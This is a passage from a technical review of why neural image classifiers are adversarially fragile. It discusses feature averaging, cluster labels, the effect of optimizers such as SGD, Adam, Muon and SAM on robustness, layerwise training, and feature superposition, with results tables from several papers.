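A classifier that is robust to small changes in features is also robust to small changes in pixels only if the network that computes the features does not magnify those pixel changes. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines a limit on this magnification with a classifier calculated directly from each class's mean and covariance. It reports provable robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that matches or exceeds that of other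 certified methods. The cluster structure in such features thus seems real enough for a classifier to use, at least without relying on gradient descent to find it.

### One label per cluster

Li and colleagues kept ReLU and changed the labels. Their theorem for two class labels, which assumes fixed output weights and perpendicular cluster centres of length √d, gives the averaged weights explicitly. After enough steps, the input weights of every neuron with a positive output weight are close to

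λ × (sum of the positive centres) / d,

with the same λ for all of them, and the negative neurons do the same with the negative centres. The resulting network is accurate but, as in Frei and colleagues' theorem for k clusters, perturbations of order √(d/k) fool it. Nothing in the loss rewards a neuron for distinguishing one positive cluster from another.

The theorem requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰ and the number of examples at least as fast as k⁷, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that means about ten billion dimensions and ten million examples, ignoring constants. In a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the same averages appeared after 100 steps.

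For their contrasting result, Li and colleagues labelled each example with its cluster and gave the network a separate output for every cluster, each with its own few neurons. A softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. They classified each example by adding the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones. They proved that each output's neurons then align with its cluster, and that the classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, the best order possible.

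The softmax replaces the biases of the robust network. Suppose each output equals λ at its own centre. An attacker who raises 50 negative components by the same amount gains no more than by raising one of them by that amount plus ln(50)/λ, or about 3.9/λ. This extra amount shrinks as λ grows during training.

Cluster labels do not guarantee robustness, though. Li and colleagues constructed a network in which each output responds to the sum of all the centres in its class plus an extra copy of its own centre. At the first centre in the 100-cluster example, the correct output is 2, the other positive outputs are 1 and the negative outputs are 0. The network identifies every cluster correctly, and scaling up its weights brings the loss as close to zero as desired. But a perturbation of length 0.2 can change the predicted class. It lowers every positive component by 0.02 and raises every negative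 one by 0.02, which reduces the correct output to 0.98 and increases the negative outputs to 1.02.

### Tests on merged image classes

To test the theory on photographs, Li and colleagues merged the first five CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) into one class and the remaining five into another. They replaced the final layer of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 with a two-layer network, then trained that network. With the two merged labels, each neuron's weights had similar angles to the average features of all five original classes in its merged class, whereas with the original ten labels, each neuron's weights mostly matched the average features of a single class.

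The ResNet-18 was presumably trained on the ten usual labels, which may be why its features formed ten clusters. This is less of a concern because Li and colleagues got a similar pattern with features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Both tests concern only the layers that combine features, so they don't show whether earlier layers average anything.

They also trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with either two labels or ten, and tested them all on the two-class task. As the perturbations grew, the networks trained with ten labels were more robust than those trained with two, under both l2 and l-infinity attacks.

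These tests computed the two-class answer by summing the raw outputs for the five classes on each side, whereas the theorem sums the softmax probabilities. For ten noiseless clusters with centres of length 1, the averaged network fails at a distance of 0.32. A network with one ReLU neuron per cluster fails at 0.41 with summed raw outputs, but with summed softmax probabilities its distance approaches 0.71 as the weights grow. The experiment may therefore understate how much cluster labels can help.

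Ordinary CIFAR-10 training also uses ten labels, and it still produces fragile networks. If averaging causes that fragility too, the networks must be averaging finer features within each class. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks combine many local, meaningful features into one brittle feature. They cite two earlier studies in which labels for object parts made recognition more robust, which fits the conjecture but does not show that averaging caused the fragility.

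### Whether new labels fix the data or the training

Replacing the coarse labels with cluster labels changes the training data, but the brittle feature (the sum of the positive components minus the sum of the negative ones) remains just as predictive and just as easy to reverse. This suggests that the coarse labels did not cause the fragility. Cluster labels only make the feature insufficient for the training task, because it cannot distinguish clusters within a class.

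| Training labels | Accurate, robust network exists | Accurate, fragile network exists | Gradient descent finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | Yes | Yes | The fragile one |
| One per cluster | Yes | Yes | The robust one |

A learner does not need the cluster labels to find a robust rule. The clusters are visible in the inputs, and both the nearest-neighbour rule and the polynomial ReLU network can learn one from class labels alone. It is therefore more accurate to say that gradient descent on a ReLU network responds badly to coarse labels, and that finer labels lead it to a rule that was already learnable from the coarse ones. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because extra labels require extra outputs, and the softmax contributes to the robustness.

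Photographs may be different. If no learner could discover the parts of a cat from 50,000 pictures labelled with ten classes, part labels would supply missing information, and the non-robustness would come partly from the dataset. A learner that became as robust from ordinary labels as others do from part labels would rule this out.

### A thousand steps and a million

In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran study a case in which the final solution is robust and ask how long gradient descent takes to get there. The input is a single number, and the training set has one negative example at −1 and one positive example at 1. The network has two hidden neurons:

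Φ(x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂).

The best boundary is at 0, which gives a robustness margin of 1. Once the loss is low enough for both points to be on the correct side, gradient flow and gradient descent both approach this boundary. But for almost all starting weights, the gap between the margin and 1 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.

The reason is an imbalance between the neurons that training never removes. Once each neuron responds only to its own example, the boundary lies at

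(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

Every step adds the same amount to w₁ and b₁, so their difference stays fixed. w₂ falls by as much as b₂ rises, so their sum also stays fixed. The numerator therefore settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the boundary can approach 0 only because the denominator grows. With the exponential loss, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores rise, so the denominator grows only like ln(t).

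Suppose w₁ starts at 2.85, w₂ at −0.25 and both biases at 0, and the step size is 0.3. The update rules then give these values:

| Steps | Position of the boundary | Robustness margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The remaining gap roughly halves between a thousand training steps and a million, and halves again by about a trillion. The network starts with the best possible margin because zero biases put the boundary at 0. Training reduces this margin before slowly restoring it. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that such slow recovery occurs with constant probability under standard random initialization.

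They also ran gradient descent from 10,000 random starting points. Of these runs, 2,368 classified both examples correctly, and in about a tenth of those the numerator settled at 1 or more. To get within 0.01 of the best margin, such a run needs a denominator of about 100, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

In the example above, the margin is already 83% of the best value after a thousand steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues call the convergence rate "prohibitively slow", which is fair for the last few percent of the margin. Slow convergence in that example reduces robustness far less than averaging does in the 100-cluster example, where the fragile network withstands only a seventh of the perturbation that the robust one does. Slow convergence could matter more when the starting weights leave the boundary very close to the data, as in the unused input directions that Melamed and colleagues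 studied.

Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because they can contain pairs of neurons that behave in the same way, but their theorem does not establish this. For linear classifiers, researchers have found faster methods that compensate for the shrinking gradients by taking larger steps or rescaling the weights. On the same data, one type reaches the best margin at a rate of 1/t and another exponentially fast, so the slow rate for linear classifiers comes from plain gradient descent. It is uncertain whether these methods would also work for ReLU networks, since one oversized step can switch a neuron off permanently.

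## Experiments that change the optimizer or the architecture

The proofs about gradient flow concern two-layer networks trained on artificial clusters. With deep networks and real images, researchers can change one part of the training, keep the images the same, and compare the resulting networks. A difference in robustness is hardest to explain with the feature account if the more robust network is at least as accurate.

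Crawford and colleagues used adversarial training to produce a ResNet-50 with 61.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity limit of 8/255, compared with 0.7% after ordinary training. If a different optimizer or architecture closed most of this gap without training on adversarial examples or losing accuracy, that would be strong evidence that non-robustness originates in the learning algorithm.

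### SGD against Adam and RMSProp

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of images and moves each weight in proportion to its component of that gradient. Adam and RMSProp also divide each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained networks with all three optimizers on seven image datasets. They tried a wide range of learning rates and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. The table gives their results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with and without batch normalization, a common type of layer discussed below. Each number is an average over three training runs, and the attacks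 come from Croce and Hein, the developers of AutoAttack.

| Optimizer | Batch normalization | Clean accuracy | l2 limit 0.2 | l-infinity 1/255 | l-infinity 2/255 | l-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | No | 90.2% | 37.6% | 53.9% | 21.3% | 0.9% |
| Adam | No | 90.7% | 29.6% | 50.6% | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| RMSProp | No | 90.5% | 25.5% | 47.9% | 14.0% | 0.3% |
| SGD | Yes | 92.2% | 27.9% | 48.6% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
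| Adam | Yes | 93.4% | 16.0% | 37.7% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| RMSProp | Yes | 93.6% | 15.2% | 37.7% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

SGD gave the most robust network at every limit in the table. The difference was larger on MNIST, where SGD reached 31.5% robust accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 0.1, Adam 8.8% and RMSProp 7.3%. A weak attack probably doesn't explain the difference, because SGD also did best under random noise. With the strongest noise that Ma and colleagues added to the CIFAR-10 images, the SGD network without batch normalization classified 68.7% correctly, against 58.5% for Adam and 61.5% for RMSProp.

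SGD was also slightly less accurate than RMSProp and Adam on six of the seven datasets, by up to 3 percentage points. It may have been more robust because it missed some useful but brittle features, which would fit the feature account. The exception was Fashion-MNIST, where SGD had the highest clean accuracy, 91.2%, and also the highest robust accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 0.03, with 22.3% against 16.3% for RMSProp and 5.3% for Adam.

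Still, the choice of optimizer makes little difference compared with adversarial training. Without batch normalization, robust accuracy falls to 21.3% at a perturbation size of about 1.8/255 with Adam and 2/255 with SGD (interpolated from the table). At 4/255, half the usual limit, all the networks are below 1%.

### Frequencies that the classifier does not need

Ma and colleagues explain the difference by splitting each image into cosine waves of different frequencies, from slow changes in brightness to fine checkerboards. They removed more than half of these waves from the training images, either the finest or the weakest, and networks trained on the altered images still did well on the original test images. They also added random noise to the test images in one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band lowered the accuracy of all the networks about equally. Noise in the higher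 bands had little effect on networks trained with SGD but a much larger effect on the others.

A linear model with three pixels shows how an optimizer can cause non-robustness. Suppose every training image has a dot product of zero with the pattern (1, −2, 1). The gradient is a weighted sum of training images, so its dot product with the pattern is also zero. If the gradient is (3, 1, −1), for example, the dot product is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, and gradient descent doesn't change the model's sensitivity to the pattern. Adam without its memory of past gradients uses only the sign of each entry, so it moves the weights along (1, 1, −1), whose dot product with the pattern is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. The model becomes sensitive to the pattern, and the loss can't correct this because the pattern never occurs in the training data.

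Sign-based steps can therefore add to the fragility that Melamed and colleagues traced to random starting weights in unused input directions. But the effect was small in Ma and colleagues' three-dimensional simulation. The squared length of the weights was about 15% larger with sign-based steps than with gradient descent, so a perturbation only about 7% shorter would cause the same error. The effect could be larger with thousands of pixels, but they analysed only three dimensions.

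The frequency experiment is also consistent with the feature account. It shows that a network can do without the high frequencies, but they could still contain patterns that predict the label and duplicate information at lower frequencies. If an optimizer made the network rely more on these patterns, the network would be more fragile for the reason Ilyas and colleagues gave.

For deep networks, Ma and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the bounds for the separate layers. The bound was lowest for SGD on all seven datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was 26.8 for SGD, 28.7 for Adam and 37.8 for RMSProp, although the Adam and RMSProp networks were about equally robust. These bounds are too loose to explain the differences in detail.

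*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows that, on a learning problem Wilson and colleagues constructed in 2017, SGD finds a solution that is more robust to both l2 and l-infinity attacks than the one adaptive methods find. The adaptive solution also generalizes worse, so this example does not isolate robustness as well as the Fashion-MNIST result does.

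### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales a network's activations so that each channel has a standard mean and spread across the current batch of images. It makes deep networks easier to train, but on CIFAR-10 it also made them less robust. In the table above, it raised the SGD network's clean accuracy by 2 percentage points but cut its robust accuracy at 2/255 from 21.3% to 9.1%. Ma and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work by Benz and colleagues.

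The effect was less uniform on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Batch normalization raised the SGD network's clean accuracy from 59.8% to 72.2% and its robust accuracy at an l2 limit of 0.1 from 28.5% to 34.4%. With or without batch normalization, the network still correctly classified 48% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. At a limit of 0.2, this share was 22% without batch normalization and 14% with it.

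Batch normalization raises both accuracy and fragility, so the comparison can't separate the two accounts. The normalized networks may have learned more of the useful, brittle features, or the rescaling may have amplified small changes for no benefit. Either way, batch normalization is not the main cause of fragility on CIFAR-10, because the networks without it also failed at 4/255.

The CIFAR-100 networks with batch normalization are a second case in which SGD gave greater robustness without any loss of accuracy. SGD had the highest accuracy of the three optimizers, and its robust accuracy at an l2 limit of 0.1 was 34.4%, compared with 27.6% for Adam and 23.8% for RMSProp.

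### Training for thousands of epochs

Lyu and Li tested whether a real network becomes more robust as longer training raises its normalized margin, its lowest score relative to the size of its weights. They removed nearly all the biases from a four-layer convolutional network to make it homogeneous, then trained it on MNIST for up to 10,000 epochs (passes through the training images).

With a constant learning rate, the normalized margin grew very slowly. Lyu and Li therefore raised the learning rate as the loss fell, which compensates for the shrinking gradients. They then measured robustness with the Carlini–Wagner l2 attack at five points in training.

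| Epochs | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00006 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00010 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

On test images, all five networks were about equally robust to perturbations shorter than 0.2, but robustness to longer ones rose steadily with more training, up to 935 epochs. The last 9,000 epochs added little or nothing at some perturbation sizes, even though the margin more than doubled. Lyu and Li suggest that the network may also have become more sensitive to its input, which would cancel part of the benefit of a larger margin. They did not compare these networks with an adversarially trained one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between the two longer training closes.

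Very long training can also produce robustness through numerical faults. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) examines networks that appear to become robust to PGD long after fitting their training data. Some researchers had linked this to grokking, a sudden late improvement on new data. The paper reports on a four-layer, fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits for ten million steps. With Adam's default settings, robustness to PGD appeared late, but the loss became very unstable and accuracy deteriorated.

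Adam divides each step by a running average of gradient size plus a tiny constant, normally 10⁻⁸. Late in training the gradients almost vanish, so Adam divides by a number close to zero and its steps can become erratic. Raising the constant to 10⁻⁴ or switching to AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, stabilized the loss, and the late robustness disappeared. The paper also attributes this robustness to softmax collapse, in which the network's scores grow so large that rounding errors distort the probabilities and their gradients. A PGD attack may then have no useful gradient to follow. Experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 supported the same explanation.

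Lyu and Li's result is less open to this objection. They used SGD, calculated the tiny losses in a way that avoids rounding problems, and got similar robustness curves when they varied the attack settings.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the images. At each step it searches for the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, then adjusts the original weights to lower the loss at that point. This favors solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Some researchers have suggested that SAM, like adversarial training, encourages a network to learn robust features.

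Crawford and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, using PGD attacks and their score for separating adversarial bugs from attacks on shared features. A score below 0.10 suggests a bug.

| l-infinity limit | Robust accuracy, SGD | Robust accuracy, SAM | Score below 0.10, SGD | Score below 0.10, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
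| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The following counts assume that both networks classify about 94% of unaltered images correctly. At 1/255, SAM reduces likely bugs from about 18 to 4 per 100 test images, while other successful attacks stay at about 10, so the whole gain in robustness comes from fewer bugs. At 3/255, likely bugs fall from about 36 to 14 per 100 images, but other successful attacks rise from about 55 to 73. At this perturbation size, PGD can usually fool the network by changing shared features when it doesn't find a bug.

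SAM did not make those features any harder to change. The average l2 perturbation needed to change them enough to fool the network was 0.38 with both SGD and SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it was 0.65 with SGD, 0.59 with SAM and 1.03 with adversarial training.

These results suggest that changing the optimizer can fix part of the fragility without removing any useful feature. However, Nakkiran's attack, which is designed to find bugs, would be a harder test of SAM than PGD is. The remaining fragility may not come from the data, because the score doesn't distinguish shared features from flaws that recur in every training run.

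### Optimizers within adversarial training

In adversarial training too, the optimizer may be part of the reason that networks fall short in accuracy and robustness. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) first studied linear classifiers and proved that adversarial training with gradient flow approaches the weights with the smallest Euclidean length that classify every perturbed training example correctly. But an l-infinity attack of size ε can change a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and this sum can differ between weights of the same Euclidean length. For weights of Euclidean length 1, it is 10 if they are spread evenly over 100 inputs and 1 if a single input has all the weight. Gradient flow's bias toward small Euclidean length doesn't favor either classifier, but the attack can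 change the score of the first by ten times as much.

Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, favors a small sum of absolute weights instead. In simulations on artificial data, it generalized about as well as gradient descent in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few examples, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data was more than 20 percentage points smaller with coordinate descent. Gradient descent did much better when Tsilivis and colleagues wrote each weight as a difference of two squares. This makes gradient descent favor a small sum of absolute weights too, without changing which classifiers the model can represent.

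They found a smaller effect on real images, with a one-hidden-layer ReLU network that distinguished handwritten 2s from 7s. In ordinary training, gradient descent and sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, gave similar test accuracy. In adversarial training at an l-infinity limit of 0.2, both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent had 4.11 percentage points higher robust accuracy on the test images. In Ma and colleagues' analysis of ordinary training, however, sign-based steps made linear models more fragile, so whether such steps help or hurt robustness depends on the training objective and the attack.

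*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares optimizers in adversarial training of larger networks. Muon is a recent optimizer that adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update stretches inputs about equally in every direction. Yan and colleagues prove that Muon with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) limits how much a layer can magnify a change to its input. But with their weight decay of 0.0005, the proven limit is a factor of about 2,000 per layer, far too high to make the network provably robust. They describe the limit as a property of the training process, not a tight guarantee of robustness.

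The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, on CIFAR-10 for networks trained and tested at an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The figures are for the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on a validation set. AdamW is Adam with a different form of weight decay.

| Network | Parameters | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 78.6% / 45.8% | 65.2% / 39.6% | 78.0% / 43.9% |
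| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 80.0% / 44.1% | 69.9% / 42.5% | 83.2% / 46.7% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 193 million | 76.0% / 41.1% | 73.4% / 42.6% | 82.1% / 46.6% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 64.7% / 31.0% | 17.9% / 12.1% | 60.7% / 30.4% |
| ViT-L | 303 million | 70.2% / 34.3% | 17.0% / 12.9% | 60.4% / 31.8% |

On the largest convolutional network, Muon gave 6.1 percentage points more clean accuracy than SGD and 5.5 points more robust accuracy. So the SGD network had not reached the point where the data would force it to lose accuracy to become more robust. At least some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training can therefore come from the optimizer.

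The size of Muon's advantage is less certain. SGD did worse on the larger convolutional networks than on the smallest, which suggests its settings did not suit them. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 trained against two types of attack, SGD reached 22.2% robust accuracy under l-infinity attacks, ahead of Muon at 19.0% and AdamW at 7.6%. Yan and colleagues think Muon needs more careful tuning at that scale. All the figures in the table are far below the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

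Some of the differences come from how robustness changes late in training. On WideResNet-34-10, robust accuracy fell from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 37.2% at the end with SGD, and from 46.7% to 43.8% with Muon. When Yan and colleagues used SAM within adversarial training, robust accuracy was 46.1% at the best checkpoint and 46.2% at the end. SAM therefore seems to help prevent this late decline, although it doesn't produce robust features on its own.

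Every network in these comparisons was trained on adversarial examples, so the results show that the optimizer affects how well adversarial training works, but not whether Muon would make an ordinarily trained network more robust.

### Width and transformers

The same experiments also test the effect of width fairly cleanly, because the two WideResNets have the same depth but one has twice as many channels and four times as many parameters. Doubling the width lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 percentage points with SGD and changed it by about 0.1 points with AdamW and Muon. Greater width therefore did not make these networks more robust, much as larger convolutional networks remained fragile on Richardson and Weiss's synthetic faces.

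The small PreActResNet-18 was more robust than both WideResNets when trained with SGD but less robust than both when trained with Muon. A comparison using only one optimizer could therefore have been misleading about whether larger networks are more fragile.

The vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L, were less robust than the convolutional networks with every optimizer. But they were also less accurate on clean images, and transformers generally need more images than CIFAR-10 provides to train well from scratch. With SGD, ViT-B still correctly classified 48% of the images it had gotten right before the attack, compared with 58% for PreActResNet-18, so lower clean accuracy explains some of the difference but not all of it. Yan and colleagues also trained the two kinds of network with different learning rates, which may have contributed to the difference.

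The order reversed when Yan and colleagues tested l1 attacks on the same networks, which had been trained only against l-infinity attacks. L1 attacks limit the sum of all the pixel changes, so they allow large changes to a few pixels. With SGD, ViT-B kept 32.6% robust accuracy and ViT-L 35.0%, while the three convolutional networks kept about 8%. Because all the networks were trained on the same images against the same attacks, the architecture seems to affect which other perturbations a network can withstand.

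The optimizer's effect on ordinary training does not seem to be specific to convolutional networks. Ma and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final classifier on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They report results consistent with their main finding that SGD produces more robust networks than Adam and RMSProp. Since the feature-extracting layers were identical in every case, the differences in robustness must come from how the classifiers used the features.

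### Training one layer at a time

In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained the hidden layers one at a time instead of end to end, starting with the first and freezing each layer before training the next. Each layer's loss had two parts. One kept the ratio of the distance between images of different classes to the distance between images of the same class, measured in the layer's activations, close to a chosen value slightly above 1. The other rewarded correct classification by a fixed, randomly chosen linear classifier attached to the layer.

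The experiments used fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, trained on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The networks were about as accurate on clean images as ordinarily trained networks, and they withstood larger perturbations. Classifiers that used the deeper layers were more robust than those that used the first layer, which fits the idea that each layer makes the classes easier to separate.

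The main weakness of this evidence is that, apart from random noise, the main experiments used only the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. PGD might succeed where it failed. The hidden neurons also use tanh, which is almost flat for large inputs, so the gradient an attacker relies on can be uninformative. The networks also withstood random noise better, which a misleading gradient can't explain, but random noise is a much easier test than a deliberate attack.

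Even if the robustness holds up against stronger attacks, the experiment doesn't show whether it comes from the loss or from the layerwise training, because both were changed. Training a network end to end with the same distance ratios would separate the two. If that network were equally robust, the benefit would come from the loss, and ordinary backpropagation would not be the cause of non-robustness.

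Ren and colleagues attribute the robustness to smoother representations, in which the activations of deeper layers vary mainly in a few directions. Min and Vidal suggest nearly the opposite for their polynomial ReLU networks on MNIST, whose activations varied in more directions than those of the fragile ReLU networks. The number of directions alone therefore does not predict how robust a network is.

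## Features packed into too few dimensions

The way a network stores features may also make it fragile. In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear, that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. Unlike the features that Ilyas and colleagues define, it need not predict the label. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. In feature averaging, by contrast, neurons mix class features even when the layer has room to keep them apart.

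### Why a network shares dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values x into fewer hidden dimensions and then rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

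With five features and two hidden dimensions, the features the network represented depended on their sparsity. When all the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

For example, suppose a network has one hidden dimension for two equally important features, each present with probability p, independently of the other. The network can drop one feature and always output its average value, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store the two in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂. The ReLU then recovers both values exactly unless both features are present, and the expected error is p²/3. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error if p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 0.1, the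 error is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without it.

With two hidden dimensions, the network could store both features without error. Superposition therefore depends on both how often features occur together in the data and how many dimensions the architecture provides.

### How overlap helps an attacker

Suppose a network stores two features, with values x₁ and x₂, along directions of length 1 whose dot product is 0.2. Its readout of feature 1 is then x₁ + 0.2x₂. Raising x₂ by 0.05 raises this readout by only 0.01, which is harmless.

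If 100 features share 20 dimensions, the typical overlap can't be much below 0.2, and each feature can overlap with 99 others. An attacker can change each of these by 0.05, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering those with a negative one. The readout of feature 1 then rises by

99 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99,

so a feature that is absent looks fully present. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 0.50. In a network with a separate dimension for each feature, the attacker would have to change feature 1 itself by 0.99.

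Trained networks often have a negative bias that partly protects them. On ordinary inputs, few features are present and their contributions partly cancel, so a bias of −0.3, say, removes most of the interference. The attack aligns all the contributions, so the readout is still 0.69 after the bias is applied.

Overlap between features gives the attacker a limited advantage. If the 100 directions are spread evenly across the 20 dimensions, the most efficient l2 attack changes a readout by √(100/20), or about 2.2, times its own length. Shrinking the necessary perturbation tenfold through overlap would take 100 features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the effect can build up in a deep network because an attacker can exploit the overlap again at every layer.

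### Varying superposition in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with l2 perturbations one tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More data would not help, because superposition is still the best solution with unlimited sparse data. But they were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

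Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks, varying the share of inputs that contained a given feature from 100% down to 10%. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, measured by how much an attack increased the reconstruction error. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, so it depends on more than the number of features per dimension.

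Sparsity is an imperfect control because changing it also changes the inputs. Gorton and Lewis think this should work against their result, since fewer active features leave an attacker fewer open ReLUs to exploit. They also kept sparsity fixed and trained new networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. These networks were more robust and had fewer features per dimension. In a pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the average overlap was about half as large. But many of the new networks were more robust than we would expect from their level of superposition, so adversarial training must have changed something else too, perhaps the arrangement of the features.

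### How the arrangement shapes attacks and transfer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied the arrangement in a classification task. Each input contains numbers that count as evidence for different classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. This rule also gives the correct class for an attacked input, so they could count as successful only the attacks that changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

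Their network has two linear layers. An encoder E compresses the input, and the score for class c is the dot product of the compressed input with a direction w_c. To raise the score of class b relative to class a, the most efficient l2 perturbation is proportional to

Eᵀ(w_b − w_a).

In the trained networks, the encoder stored the evidence for each class roughly along that class's direction. The attack therefore changes the evidence for a third class, c, in proportion to the dot product of w_c with w_b − w_a.

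For example, suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and the attack moves an input from class 1 to class 2 by adding w₂ − w₁. If w₃ = (1, 1)/√2, its dot product with w₂ − w₁ is 0, so the attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If w₃ = (1, −1)/√2, the dot product is −√2, so the attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by more than it changes the evidence for class 1 or class 2. To someone looking only at the input, the change to class 3 would seem arbitrary.

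PGD's perturbations closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which PGD would largely follow with or without superposition. More convincingly, when Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes no longer affected the evidence for that class.

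They also varied the number of classes and the width of the hidden layer. The table gives robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.2.

| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can't explain the whole pattern, although having more may make the task harder, because the network with ten classes in five dimensions was far more robust than the one with six classes in two. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct answer.

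How often attacks transferred between networks depended on which classes tended to have evidence in the same inputs. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven classes and two hidden dimensions from different random seeds. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When each class tended to occur with one partner, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

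This complicates the distinction between bugs and features. Crawford and colleagues' score measures how much an attack affects similarly trained networks. It would probably classify most attacks on the uncorrelated data as bugs and most attacks on the ring as features of the data, even though the narrow hidden layer makes both kinds possible.

### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the models' accuracy and the average overlap between class directions, measured as an absolute cosine. Attacks were limited to an l-infinity norm of 2/255.

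| Width of the inserted layer | Average overlap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

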